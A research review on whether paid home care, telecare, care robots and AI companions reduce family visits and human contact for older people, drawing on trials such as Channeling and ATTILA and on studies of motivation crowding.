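Governments have worried for decades that families will do less for their older relatives, or stop caring for them, once the state pays for home care. *Is Family Care on the Decline?* (Tennstedt, Crawford and McKinlay, 1993) describes this fear. Researchers have tested it with one large randomised experiment and several natural experiments. Most of these cover years, while a typical AI trial lasts a few weeks.

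### Which way the effect runs

Most research on paid and family care studies how family care affects paid care, not how paid care affects family care. The two effects can differ in size, and even in sign. Suppose a daughter moves to her father's street and starts cooking for him, and he cancels his paid home help. Her care has replaced paid care, but she wouldn't necessarily stop cooking if the council sent the home help back, since she may like having dinner with him.

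Carrino, Orso and Pasini (2018), in *Demand of long-term care and benefit eligibility across European countries*, note that most of the literature estimates the effect of family care on paid care. Van Houtven and Norton, and later Bolin and colleagues, found that family care reduces the use of paid care. Bonsang, and Balia and Brau, also estimated this effect but found that the two rise together for skilled nursing care or for very disabled people.

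The imbalance arises because instrumental variables are harder to find for paid care than for family care. To estimate the effect of family care, researchers can use details about people's children, which health surveys routinely record. For paid care, the best candidates are local prices, eligibility rules and funding reforms.

The common claim that paid and family care are substitutes is therefore often based on cases like the daughter who moved closer. A council can't use such cases to predict what will happen when it sends a care worker. Unless noted otherwise, the estimates below are of the effect of paid care on family care.

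Simply comparing people who do and don't receive paid care is misleading, because people who need more help often get more of it from both paid carers and family. Someone who has just had a stroke needs more of both, so paid and family care rise together even if one is replacing some of the other. In *The relationship between formal and informal care among Chinese older adults*, an ordinary regression linked paid care to about 30 fewer hours of family care, while an instrumental-variable estimate from the same survey linked it to 476 more hours. Randomly assigning paid care keeps differences in need from distorting the comparison.

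### The Channeling experiment

In 1982 the US Department of Health and Human Services opened ten local projects for frail older people, in a trial known as Channeling. It hoped that well-organised care at home would keep them out of nursing homes. Applicants had to be at least 65, have serious trouble with everyday tasks, and either lack help they needed or depend on family support that was close to breaking down. Evaluators randomly assigned 6,340 people to a project or to a control group that continued with the services already available in the area.

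Everyone in a project got a case manager, who drew up a care plan and arranged services. At five sites, which ran the basic version, case managers had little money to spend and mostly worked with existing programmes. At the other five, which ran the funded version, they could pay for care from a common pool. Corson, Grannemann and colleagues (1986), in *Channeling Effects on Formal Community-Based Services and Housing*, found that the funded version increased visits from paid carers by nearly 80%, or two a week, at both six and twelve months. The basic version increased them by 22% at six months and by somewhat less later. Personal care and housekeeping grew most in both versions.

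Christianson (1986), in *Channeling Effects on Informal Care*, found no evidence that the basic version of Channeling reduced family care. Under the funded version, some relatives and friends withdrew from particular tasks. At six months, 64.5% of the treatment group living at home had family help with meals, compared with 69.7% of the control group. For housework, laundry or shopping, the figures were 74.6% and 80.8%. For every four or five additional people who had paid help with a task, about one fewer had family help with it.

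The people who withdrew seem to have been mostly friends and neighbours. At six months, 19.4% of the treatment group had a friend or neighbour helping them, compared with 24.3% of the control group, making the treatment group's rate about a fifth lower. The main carers, mostly daughters and spouses, did no less overall, and Christianson detected no change in the total number of family visits or hours of care. Losing a neighbour who visits once a week would barely change the total amount of care, but it could still be a serious loss for someone who sees few people.

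At twelve months, main carers in the funded version helped with eating 0.38 times a day on average, compared with 0.21 in the control group. Christianson suggests that paid workers gave them more time for tasks that outsiders can't easily take on. At six months, 27.6% of main carers in the funded version said they found life not very satisfying, compared with 35.6% in the control group.

Crowding out was probably low because of how the trial selected people. Applicants lacked help or were about to lose it, so much of the new care met needs that nobody had been meeting. The control group also used a lot of paid care, worth $3,000 to $4,000 a year for someone who stayed at home throughout. If families cut back mainly when the first care worker arrives, many would have done so in both groups, and comparing the groups would not show that reduction.

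Paid care can also change whom people live with. Using the Channeling data, Pezzin, Kemper and Reschovsky (1996) found in *Does Publicly Provided Home Care Substitute for Family Care?* that generous home care made unmarried people more likely to live independently, and less likely to share a household or live in a nursing home. Any resulting loss of family care appeared to be small, but the loss of company could be larger. For example, a mother who can manage in her own flat because a care worker comes no longer has breakfast with her son's family, and a count of care hours doesn't include that time together.

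A smaller randomised trial, *Respite services for caregivers* (1989), offered temporary relief to 316 people looking after someone with Alzheimer's disease. It found no evidence that paid services had replaced family care. But this was a weak test, because use of services rose only slightly, and by the same amount in both groups.

### Prices, eligibility rules and reforms in Europe

France's APA allowance pays part of the cost of home care for people over 60 with physical limitations. Perdrix and Roquebert (2021), in *Does the amount of formal care affect informal care?*, studied 2,648 people over 60 who already had paid help with housework or personal care, fewer than half of whom received the allowance. As an instrumental variable, they used the lowest price that a local authority had set for a regulated provider, which ranged from about €12 to €22 an hour. People use more paid care where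 it is cheaper, and they assume that the price affects family care only by changing how much paid care people use.

Perdrix and Roquebert estimate that an additional hour of paid care a week lowers the chance of receiving any family care by 2.6 percentage points, from an average of 57%. They found no significant change in hours among people who still received family care. They also point out that people with a professional carer may stop thinking of a relative's visits as care and so not report them, which could explain some of the drop.

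Carrino and colleagues found the opposite in Austria, Germany, France and Belgium. They used 2004 and 2006 survey data on 7,781 people aged 65 and over, all with children living elsewhere. Their instrument was whether each person would qualify for public home care under local rules, which differed enough that two people with the same needs could get different amounts of paid care. For example, an 85-year-old who needed help with dressing, getting out of bed, cooking, shopping and housework would qualify in Wallonia, the mainly French-speaking part of Belgium, but not in Germany.

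People who received more paid care because of these rules also received more family care. Carrino and colleagues estimate that a 10% increase in paid hours would raise the share of people with family care from 19.9% to 20.8%. But their survey did not record hours of help from people in the same home, so the results would not show whether a husband stopped washing his wife when a nurse began to visit.

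Perdrix and Roquebert suggest two other reasons for the disagreement. Carrino and colleagues included people with no paid care, so their estimate partly reflects what happens when paid care begins, while the French study covers only increases for people who already have some. The European data are also about ten years older.

Studies of Scotland include care within the home. *The Impacts of Free Universal Elderly Care* (Hollingsworth, 2021) finds that when Scotland introduced free personal care for people aged 65 and over, the probability of caring for someone in the same household, usually a spouse, fell by around 18%. People who continued to provide such care did so for 1.3 fewer hours a week. *Does It Matter Who Cares for You?* (2022) also finds that the reform made people less likely to receive personal care from family and reduced the hours they received. Saloniki and colleagues' English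 data also suggest that paid care reduces family care.

Norway expanded home care through a reform of national funding. In *Lifting the Burden*, Løken, Lundberg and Riise (2017) found that the expansion reduced insured absences from work among adult daughters. In an earlier version (2014), they reported a particularly strong effect among daughters without siblings and found no effect on sons. They inferred that paid care had replaced care from daughters who had nobody to share the work with. But absence from work is an indirect measure of family care, since a daughter who takes less time off to look after her mother may still visit her outside working hours.

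### Why family care rose in the United States

Medicaid once paid for long-term care only in institutions such as nursing homes. In the early 1980s it began to let states fund care at home through programmes called waivers. *Formal long-term care expansions and their ripple effects on family care* (2026) compares adults in states that expanded these programmes at different times to see how they responded when more paid care became available to their parents. It uses about 20,600 observations from 1998 to 2018 of people aged 40 to 70 who were healthy at the start.

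After an expansion, adult children were 5 percentage points more likely to provide any family care, a 14% increase relative to the average. They were 2 points (20%) more likely to provide personal care and 5 points (14%) more likely to run errands. These increases vanished within two to three years. The adult children's health also declined, and slightly fewer took part in the labour force, but these effects were temporary too.

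Liu and Zai (2023), in *The Unintended Effect of Medicaid Aging Waivers on Informal Caregiving*, explain how paid home care can give relatives more to do. Cheaper home care gives relatives a reason to do less, but it also helps parents stay at home instead of entering a nursing home. Parents at home need someone to shop and pick up prescriptions. They estimate that a 10% increase in spending on Medicaid waivers for older people raised the chance of an adult child providing care by 0.1 percentage points. The same increase made mothers 0.4% less likely to live in a nursing home and slightly more likely to live with or near a child.

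If this explanation is right, the increase doesn't show that paid and family care are complements. A nursing home provides paid care around the clock, whereas home care may amount to a few hours a week. A mother who stays home because of the waiver could therefore get less paid care than she would have in a nursing home, with her daughter making up part of the difference. Family care would then have replaced paid care, even though family care and the home-care budget rose together. Channeling did not change the share of people living outside institutions, which may be why it didn't increase family care.

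Family care may also rise because paid care creates work for relatives. Perdrix and Roquebert mention the administrative tasks that paid care brings, and suggest that its arrival can alert relatives to how serious a parent's limitations are. The administrative work would fit the temporary rise in the United States, since a daughter might spend months arranging the service and then have less to do. But the care she gives could also fall because her parent dies or becomes too frail to stay at home.

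Public care can also affect family care by saving the family money. Carrino and colleagues draw on a model by Stabile, Laporte and Coyte in which a family uses all the public care it can get and can buy more privately. Suppose a widow gets five public hours a week and pays for another three. If the council raises her allowance to seven, she can buy one hour instead of three and still have eight. The family saves money, so her son can afford to work a little less and help her more. In a family that buys no private care, the two extra public hours increase the total amount of paid care, and the model predicts that relatives will do less.

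*The relationship between formal and informal care* (2012) examined 471 adults receiving Medicaid personal care in Texas and found no significant relationship between hours of paid care and hours of family care, with or without an instrumental variable. How much help people needed and whether a potential carer was available mattered more. The paper concludes that relatives would not make up for a cut in paid care, though a sample of this size could miss a modest effect.

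Evidence from an actual cut supports that conclusion. Liu and Zai cite McKnight's finding that when Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, reduced its payments for home visits in the 1990s, people received fewer visits and other care did not replace them. Relatives may never have reduced their own care, or they may have reduced it and not resumed it after the cut. Liu and Zai also cite Orsini's finding that limits on these visits led more older people to share a home. Pezzin and colleagues found that fewer did so when home care increased.

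### Crowd-out rates for paid care

Few of these studies measured hours of both paid and family care, so most of the crowd-out rates below are approximate or unknown:

| Setting | Change in family care | Crowd-out rate |
|---|---|---|
| Channeling, funded version | No detectable change in hours | Not distinguishable from zero |
| France | Chance of any family care down 2.6 points per paid hour | About 8% to 61%, depending on which care stopped |
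| Austria, Germany, France and Belgium | 43 more minutes from children per paid hour | −72%, if the link is causal |
| Texas | No significant change in hours | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Scotland | Care within the home less likely and shorter | Positive, size unknown |
| Norway | Not measured; daughters missed less work | Probably positive, size unknown |
| US waiver expansions | Chance of giving care up 5 points, then back to normal | Unknown, because the estimates are not in hours |

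Measured in people rather than hours, family help in Channeling fell 1 point for every 4 to 5 points of additional paid help, a ratio of 20% to 25%. This ratio can't be read as a crowd-out rate in hours, because the people who stopped helping may have been doing very little.

The French range depends on how much family care people were getting before they lost it. If 100 people each get one more hour of paid care, about 2.6 of them stop receiving family care. If those people had been getting 23.6 hours a week, the average among people in the sample who had family care, the group loses about 61 hours of family care for 100 paid hours, or 61%. If they had been getting only three hours a week, it loses about 8 hours, or 8%. The lower end seems more plausible, because a small arrangement is easier to give up than daily care. Perdrix and Roquebert describe their effect as near zero, but a small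 drop in the chance of receiving family care could still mean a substantial loss of hours.

The 43-minute figure comes from an earlier version of the European study (Carrino, Orso and Pasini, 2015), which used an ordinary regression for care from children, so declining health could explain part of it. For all family care from outside the household, the same version used the eligibility instrument and estimated that an additional hour of paid care increases family care by more than eight hours. An average response that large is hard to believe, and the instrument was weak in this part of the analysis.

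### Which care families give up

It seems fairly clear that paid care can replace some family care, though an hour of paid care rarely seems to reduce family care by a full hour. The evidence is less consistent about which tasks families give up. Channeling reduced family help with meals, housework and transport, while the Scottish reform reduced family help with washing, dressing and other personal care. The difference may reflect what each programme paid for, since Scotland made personal care free while Channeling's funded version covered a broad range of services. In the United States, the 2026 study finds a short-lived rise in both personal care and errands, whereas Liu and Zai find a rise only in errands.

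These studies provide the least evidence about company, the outcome that matters most for AI companions. Perdrix and Roquebert come closest to measuring it by asking about moral support. When paid hours rose 2.7-fold, the chance of family help with daily activities fell by 25 percentage points, while the chance of moral support fell by a statistically insignificant 7 points. They conclude that paid care does not affect moral support, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 30 points to a rise of about 17, so a large fall is possible.

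There is little direct evidence that paid care replaces family care mainly when needs are light. Christianson found no sign that Channeling's effects varied with clients' characteristics. The French effect was about as large among people receiving the home-care allowance, who must have physical limitations to qualify, as in the whole sample. The idea is common and plausible, since severely disabled people need all the help they can get, but Bonsang's evidence for it concerns the effect of family care on paid care.

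Results also differ by relationship. In Channeling, friends and neighbours withdrew, while in Scotland mainly spouses did. In France, people became less likely to receive help from partners and children as a group, and also from more distant relatives, friends and neighbours. The drop was statistically significant for care by women but not for care by men, though the estimate for men is so imprecise that the difference may be due to chance. There is better evidence from Norway that daughters respond more than sons. Averages over all relatives can easily hide an effect on an only daughter.

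The effect on family care differs between countries even when the policies look similar. Liu and Zai compare their American estimate with earlier ones from Canada and Europe, where spending increases of about the same size reduced the chance of giving care by 0.3 and 0.15 percentage points respectively. To explain the difference, they suggest that the American carers in their study were older and had less to lose by caring, and that their parents may have had a stronger wish to stay at home.

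Some countries also give older people cash, which they may use to pay relatives. *Cash-for-care and its impact on older adults’ informal and formal long-term care* estimates that recipients in continental Europe are about three times as likely to use family care, with a stronger effect in Austria and Germany. But cash doesn't seem to explain Carrino and colleagues' finding that paid care made family care more likely. The result held when they looked only at France and Wallonia, where they could use rules for services rather than cash.

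### From paid carers to AI

The same problem of telling cause from effect applies to AI. A survey might find that people with many friends use AI companions less. This could be because friends reduce the need for a chatbot, just as the daughter's cooking reduced the need for a home help. The finding would not show that chatbots reduce friendships.

The evidence on unmet need probably applies to AI too. New help has less to displace when nobody was meeting the need, which supports the claim that AI can fill a gap for very isolated people. Researchers studying AI should also ask about neighbours and acquaintances, because Channeling would have looked harmless to anyone who asked only about the main carer. They should also follow people for longer than a month. A study of the Medicaid expansions that stopped after the first year could have reported a rise in family care and missed that the rise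 later disappeared.

The tasks are less comparable. A care worker mostly takes over cooking, cleaning and washing, so relatives can still sit and talk, whereas an AI companion takes over the talking. Even a precise finding that care workers don't reduce relatives' moral support would therefore not show that AI companions don't reduce it. AI assistants are more like paid care because they can take over chores such as ordering groceries and filling in forms, though they can't help with physical tasks such as bathing.

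Paid care is also limited in ways that AI is not. It costs money, usually depends on an assessment, and stops when the worker goes home, so relatives still have plenty to do. A chatbot is available all night. On the other hand, families usually know when a care worker visits and can plan around it, but a son may not know that his mother talks to a chatbot, so he wouldn't visit less because of it. She may still call him less.

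The most important difference between paid care and AI assistance is that a paid carer is a person. In the earlier example of a 30% crowd-out rate, the man got 10 hours of paid care and lost 3 hours of family care, so he had 7 more hours with other people. If an AI system had supplied the 10 hours, he would have had 3 fewer. Paid care reduces total time with people only if the crowd-out rate exceeds 100%, but AI assistance reduces it at any rate above zero.

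When neighbours stopped helping during Channeling, the people they had helped were getting about two more visits a week from paid carers. But if a neighbour stops visiting an older woman because she now has a chatbot, nobody else visits her instead.

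## Whether telecare, monitoring and robots reduce visits and staff time

Older people had alarms and sensors in their homes long before chatbots, and trials have followed users of these devices for up to two years. A falls detector provides no company to replace a lost visit, apart from an occasional call from a monitoring centre.

Care technology does four kinds of job, and each could replace a different human act:

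| Job | Examples | What a person might stop doing |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Falls detectors, door sensors, cameras | Dropping in to check that someone is all right |
| Connecting | Video calls | Visiting in person |
| Doing tasks | Lifting robots, medicine dispensers | Lifting someone, or coming round to give them their tablets |
| Keeping company | Companion robots, smart speakers, AI check-in calls | Chatting, or ringing to ask how someone is |

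Of these technologies, only video calls let the user still talk to another person. Using technology to monitor people or do tasks for them can reduce their social contact, because a care worker who brings someone's pills may also ask about a cough or the grandchildren, which a pill dispenser doesn't do.

### Two English trials of telecare

In 2006 England's Department of Health set up the Whole System Demonstrator, which became the largest randomised trial of telecare. *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 2013) reports on 2,600 people with social care needs in Cornwall, Kent and Newham. The trial randomised general practices, so everyone at a practice was in the same group. The telecare group got a base unit, a pendant alarm and about four other devices each, such as bed sensors, falls detectors and medicine dispensers. The comparison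 group continued with usual care, which could include a pendant alarm.

Steventon and colleagues were concerned that telecare might replace face-to-face contact in home care. Over 12 months, the telecare group received an average of 15.41 weeks of publicly funded home care, compared with 15.36 weeks in the comparison group. The margin of error was about 1.8 weeks either way, so telecare is unlikely to have changed the number of weeks by much more than a tenth.

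This suggests that councils did not withdraw home care altogether, but it does not show that care workers came as often as before. Suppose a woman gets two visits a day, one of them a 15-minute call to make sure she takes her tablets. If the council replaces that call with a dispenser, she loses seven visits a week, but each week still counts as a week with home care in the trial. Only about a third of participants had received council-funded social care in the three months before the trial, so most had no council-funded visits to lose. The analysis did not measure family visits.

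The base units came from Tunstall, a telecare company. *The Impact on Ambulance Mobilisations of an Increasing Age Profile*, part of Tunstall's research programme, mentions a company-funded analysis of telecare in Lancashire that found very large savings in social care costs. But the government's trial found no significant reduction in the use of services. Savings in social care can come from sending fewer care workers, so a council that reads about them needs to know what produced them.

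ATTILA, a later trial reported in *Assistive technology and telecare to maintain independent living at home* (Gathercole, Bradley and colleagues, 2021), came closer to measuring human care. It randomly assigned 495 people with dementia in 12 English council areas to a full or a basic package of telecare. Professionals tailored the full package to each person's needs. The basic package was a pendant alarm, smoke and carbon monoxide detectors, and a key safe. England's public health research funder paid for the trial. Over two years, the full package did not significantly delay people's move into a care home.

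At each assessment, researchers asked about home care visits and the main carer's unpaid hours over the previous three months. These are the averages for people still living at home:

| Assessment | Home care visits, full package | Home care visits, basic package | Unpaid hours, full package | Unpaid hours, basic package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 57 | 60 | 564 | 661 |
| 12 weeks | 67 | 66 | 641 | 721 |
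| 24 weeks | 82 | 71 | 668 | 732 |
| 52 weeks | 86 | 92 | 654 | 794 |
| 104 weeks | 98 | 110 | 656 | 777 |

Home care visits rose in both groups, with no consistent difference between them. Main carers in the full-package group gave 97 fewer hours per three months than those in the basic group at the start, and 120 fewer at two years. The gap therefore widened by 23 hours, or just under two hours a week, so the two-year figure alone overstates any crowding out. Compared with the start, the gap was 32 hours narrower at 24 weeks and 43 hours wider at one year.

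By two years the trial had data on unpaid hours for only about 90 people in each group. The margin of error on the 120-hour gap is roughly 200 hours either way, so there could have been no loss of family care or a large one.

One result was statistically significant. At one year, the estimated value of unpaid care over three months was £2,151 lower with the full package. The gap had been £625 at the start and was £364 at two years, so this is weak evidence of a lasting fall.

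In the Channeling experiment, the people who stopped helping were mostly friends and neighbours. In ATTILA, the share of participants who had help from relatives or friends other than the main carer rose from 48% to 60% with the basic package, but was 57% at both the start and the end with the full package. The extra telecare may have made other people less likely to step in as the dementia progressed, but with so few participants left, the difference could easily be due to chance.

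People with the full package also rated their own quality of life lower than those with the basic one, although carers who rated it on their behalf reported no such difference. One possible reason is that the full package left people with less company. Another is that the devices disrupted their daily lives, as researchers saw in some homes.

Both trials compared more telecare with less, and neither had a group without telecare. In ATTILA, the full-package group had only about one more device on average than the basic group. As in Channeling, this kind of comparison would not detect cutbacks that families made as soon as the first help arrived.

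Hours of care are also different from visits. Davies, Brini and colleagues (2020) report in *The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well‐being* that, at the start of the ATTILA trial, about half of the main carers lived with the person they looked after, another quarter visited at least once a day, and the rest visited less often. They did not treat visiting as an outcome, so their results can't show whether telecare changed how often relatives came.

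### A son's peace of mind

Researchers saw one relative cut his visits. *Placing assistive technology and telecare in everyday practices of people with dementia* (Lariviere, Poland and colleagues, 2021) describes nine households from ATTILA's full-package group, which a fieldworker observed for 208 hours in total. One person with dementia, called Arthur Clyde in the paper, lived alone. His son Mark worked from Arthur's front room on weekdays and came at least one day each weekend to check that his father had heated up and eaten his meals.

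Mark visited his father, Arthur, less after Arthur started wearing a falls detector. He told the fieldworker that he had "peace of mind" because a call centre would let him know about a fall, so he felt able to skip visits. At weekends he phoned instead to ask whether Arthur had eaten. The detector could not replace a visit for this purpose, because it doesn't monitor meals and a man with dementia may not remember whether he has had lunch.

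Beynon, Hirani and colleagues (2012), in *The impact on carers of individuals with social care needs*, list leaving the person alone among carers' worries and suggest that telecare might relieve their anxiety. A carer who worries less about leaving may also leave more often, and the person they care for would then see less of them. The time away may well be good for the carer, such as a daughter who hasn't had a free weekend in a year.

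Davies and colleagues found no difference between the groups in carers' anxiety, depression or burden over 24 weeks. If extra telecare often reassured families as much as it did Mark, carers in the full-package group should have become less anxious. Mark's reaction may therefore be unusual, or a basic alarm may be enough to produce it.

Other families used the technology differently. Thomas Draper spent up to six hours a day with his mother, and her falls detector added to his work because he had to remind her daily to press the button if she fell. Lauren Smith, who lived in a different county from her father, took comfort from an app that seemed to show him moving around his bungalow, but she and the fieldworker later noticed that the sensor might be picking up the dog.

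Monitoring can also reduce contact outside the family. William Anansi carried a GPS tracker so that he could go out alone and his daughter could find him if he got lost. One day he left without telling her, so she traced him to a market where he often went for Caribbean food and phoned to tell him to come home. He had already eaten lunch, but people who expect such calls may go out less. Nine households can show how telecare changes contact, but not how common each change is.

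### Robots and staffing in Japanese nursing homes

Technology's effect on paid care work is easier to measure in nursing homes, because they keep staff records. Japan subsidises care robots, including lifting aids, walking aids and systems that monitor residents. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) used a 2017 survey of hundreds of Japanese nursing homes to study how robots affected staffing.

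Homes that buy robots may be larger or better run than others, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Eggleston and colleagues instead used an instrumental variable, the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidise. The subsidy usually covered half the price, up to ¥100,000 (about $1,000) per robot. They estimate that adopting robots made it easier for homes to keep staff and increased the number of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts. A Stanford University fund and a Japanese research grant paid for the work.

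Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, from the same team, also followed homes over time in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*. They found that employment and retention rose along with robot use, most of all with monitoring robots. As robots took over a larger share of particular tasks, care workers put more of their effort into "human touch" tasks. Homes with robots also used physical restraints less and had fewer residents with pressure ulcers. But Lee and colleagues report in a summary for the Cato Institute that residents fell more often in homes with robots that help people move around.

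These findings count against the fear that care homes buy robots to reduce their workforce, but the homes in the 2017 survey had little scope to cut staff. All were non-profit, and the government set their minimum staffing ratios and fixed the prices they could charge. Workers were also scarce, with about twice as many job offers per applicant as in the average Japanese occupation, so managers who couldn't fill their existing posts were unlikely to buy robots to cut jobs.

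A count of staff also doesn't show how much time residents get. A home that replaces one full-time worker with two on short shifts has more employees but perhaps no more hours of care. The shift to "human touch" tasks is more encouraging, though these may include physical care as well as conversation. The title of a summary from APARC, Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre, *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, is more confident than the evidence supports. The 2026 paper concludes only that robots "may not be detrimental" to workers or to the quality of care.

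It is also unclear how much time robots save. Eggleston and colleagues point out that few studies have found that technology consistently reduces the workload of support staff. If a robot doesn't save workers time, it doesn't give them more time to spend with residents.

### Who gets the saved minutes

Japan has since relaxed its staffing rules for some homes that use sensors and similar technology, which weakens one of the constraints that may have protected jobs in 2017. A bed sensor spares a night worker from looking into every room, so she can spend the time with a resident who can't sleep. But if the rules allow a smaller night shift, the home can cut staff and save on wages instead. The 2017 results are therefore a poor guide to what these homes will do.

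Home-care services in the Nordic countries now make some visits by video, which saves travel time. If a nurse makes six 10-minute visits, each with a 10-minute drive, they take two hours in person but one hour by video. She could use the saved hour for three more visits in person, perhaps to people who need help with washing, or the service could employ fewer nurses. The six patients still talk to a person for ten minutes, but nobody is in the home to smell spoiled milk or notice a bruise. To judge such a scheme, one would need to know how many home visits each patient had before and after it began and how the service used the saved time, which the number of video visits doesn't show.

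The same problem arises with AI note-taking, in which software listens to a consultation and drafts the clinician's notes. Suppose it saves a doctor one minute on each of 20 patients. She could spend a minute longer with each patient, see one more patient, or go home 20 minutes earlier. Evaluations of these tools usually measure time spent on notes and clinicians' burnout, and either could improve in all three cases. Only the length and number of appointments would show whether the saved time was spent with patients.

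Staff may also work longer days, since American time diaries suggest that people in jobs exposed to AI worked more after ChatGPT's release. But even if the software saves no time, patients may benefit in a way that time records also wouldn't capture, because a doctor who isn't typing can look at them while they talk.

### Companion devices for older people

Research on companion devices mostly measures loneliness. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot, probably the state's programme for the ElliQ robot, in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported a decline in loneliness. He mentions neither a control group nor who paid for the evaluation. Without a control group, a decline is hard to interpret, because people often accept help when they feel worst and many would feel better a few months later anyway. A decline in loneliness also doesn't show that people visited at least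 as often as before.

In South Korea, local authorities use AI check-in calls and companion dolls for older people who live alone. The calls could replace human contact or add to it, depending on what staff do with the answers. Some people may see a social worker more often than before if she visits everyone who sounds unwell or doesn't pick up. But if the authority uses AI calls in place of human ones, people lose a regular conversation. Asking them how much they like the doll or the calls would not show which had happened.

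In a small American study, *Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults*, Jones, Yan and colleagues (2024) gave Amazon's Alexa voice assistant to 34 people aged 50 to 98 who lived alone in independent living facilities. The participants were supposed to use it for at least half an hour a day for 12 weeks, following a routine of greetings, jokes, games, music, meditation and calls to people they already knew. Music was the most common activity.

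Average loneliness fell from 1.85 to 1.65 on a four-point scale, or about 0.3 SD, and people felt slightly better supported by others. But everyone received a voice assistant, half on a speaker with a screen and half on one without. *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults*, a review, calls the group without a screen the control arm, but comparing the two groups can show only the effect of the screen, not the effect of having a voice assistant. The study also took place just after many American cities had relaxed their COVID-19 restrictions, when residents may have been starting to see more people anyway.

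The same researchers had run even smaller studies. Jones, Hanus and colleagues (2021) gave the device to 16 people for eight weeks in *Reducing Loneliness Among Aging Adults*, and Yan, Johnson and Jones (2024) gave it to 15 people for four weeks in *The Impact of Interaction Time and Verbal Engagement with Personal Voice Assistants*. Samples this small can show that older people will use a voice assistant, but they are a weak basis for estimating how it affects loneliness.

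The comparison between the two kinds of speaker is more informative, as loneliness fell by a median of 0.45 points among people whose speaker had a screen and 0.15 among those whose speaker did not. Jones and colleagues think this is mainly because people take in more when they can both see and hear, although they also mention the stronger sense of another person's presence. Video calls may also have helped. For one participant, the device complemented human contact, since he used it to call a niece he had not seen for a long time (Bennett, 2026, *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness*).

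The 2024 study did not measure visits, and it can't separate the effect of the calls from that of the jokes and music. The researchers also told participants to make calls. People who buy their own smart speaker get no such instruction and may use it only for the weather and the radio.

### Which decision-maker reduces contact

The evidence is thin, but it points to relatives more than to the other two parties who can reduce an older person's contact. The clearest example of lost visits is Mark Clyde's decision to phone his father instead of visiting, and in ATTILA the value of unpaid care at one year was significantly lower with more telecare. There is little evidence that older people turned visitors away because they had an alarm or a sensor. Often a professional or a relative had chosen the device for them.

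The studies detected no overall cut in paid care by councils or nursing homes. But the Whole System Demonstrator would not have detected a cut in the number of visits per week, and the Japanese homes had to meet minimum staffing ratios. An organisation could also remove far more visits than any one family. A son reassured by a falls detector might skip his Saturday visits, but a council that gives 200 people medicine dispensers and cancels one daily call to each removes 1,400 visits a week, and their relatives may not know.

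## Whether outside help weakens the motive to care

Mark Clyde may have skipped visits to his father only because the falls detector made them seem less necessary. Motivation crowding would mean that he had also become less willing to help, in which case removing the detector might not have brought him back. Frey and Jegen (2000) make the same distinction in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, noting that a donor who gives less to charity because the government gives more may care about the cause as much as before.

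Almost all the research on motivation crowding is about money. AI assistance doesn't involve paying anyone to visit a parent, so the findings don't apply directly, but they give some idea of what people's willingness to help depends on.

### Paying for blood

Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy, argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying for blood makes people less willing to give it. The philosopher Peter Singer summarised and defended Titmuss's evidence in *Altruism and Commerce* (1973). In England and Wales, where donors received nothing, donations rose by 277% between 1948 and 1968. In the United States, where some blood banks bought blood, those that relied mainly on unpaid donors collected less in 1967 than in 1961. In New York, unpaid community donations fell from 20% of the supply in 1956 to 1% in 1966.

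These countries differed in much more than whether they paid for blood, and Singer accepted that the evidence was inconclusive. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that a market only adds an option, since anyone who wants to give blood for nothing still can. In reply, Singer quoted a donor from Titmuss's survey, a young machine operator who wrote that she had come forward because you can't get blood from supermarkets. He thought she would have been less likely to give if blood had been for sale, because sick people with money would no longer have needed her.

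Her reason for giving would also disappear if a machine made blood for free. Singer's argument therefore applies to AI better than most of the later research, which depends on somebody being offered money. A man who rings his widowed aunt because nobody else does might stop if he hears that a chatbot talks to her every evening.

According to Healy's *Last Best Gifts*, Titmuss's book prompted the United States to reorganise blood collection along voluntary lines. Later evidence is less favourable to his argument. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim studied American Red Cross blood drives in *Will There Be Blood?* (2012) and found that drives offering gifts attracted more donors, and that more valuable gifts attracted more still. Some of these donors would otherwise have gone to a nearby drive without gifts, so the total supply rose by less than the results of individual drives suggest. A gift may also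 look more like thanks than a cash payment does.

### The day-care centres in Haifa

The best-known experiment on motivation crowding studied parents who collected their children late from day care. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents had not arrived. The parents' contract did not mention what would happen if they were late.

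For four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Six centres, chosen at random, then put up a notice saying that parents who came ten or more minutes late would pay 10 shekels per child, a little under $3. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels, and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The fine went to the centre's owner, and the teacher who stayed late got nothing extra. At the start of week 17 the centres withdrew the fine without explanation.

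These are the average numbers of late pick-ups per centre per week:

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pickups rose over the first few weeks of the fine, settled at about twice their old level and stayed there after the fine ended. The centres had about 34 children each, so even at the end parents collected roughly nine in ten children on time.

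Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that their data can't rule out either. One is that the fine turned a favour into a service. Parents had limited their lateness because they thought the teacher was staying out of kindness, but once there was a fine, they felt free to buy as much of the teacher's extra time as they wanted. They still saw it as a service after the fine was removed.

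The other explanation is that the fine showed parents how mild the penalty for lateness was. They had not known what a centre might do to people who were often late, and some may have feared that it would exclude their child. When the fine arrived, they concluded that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. They still believed this after the fine ended, so they had no reason to become more punctual. Only the first explanation, which involves a loss of goodwill, is motivation crowding, so the result is weaker evidence for crowding than its reputation suggests.

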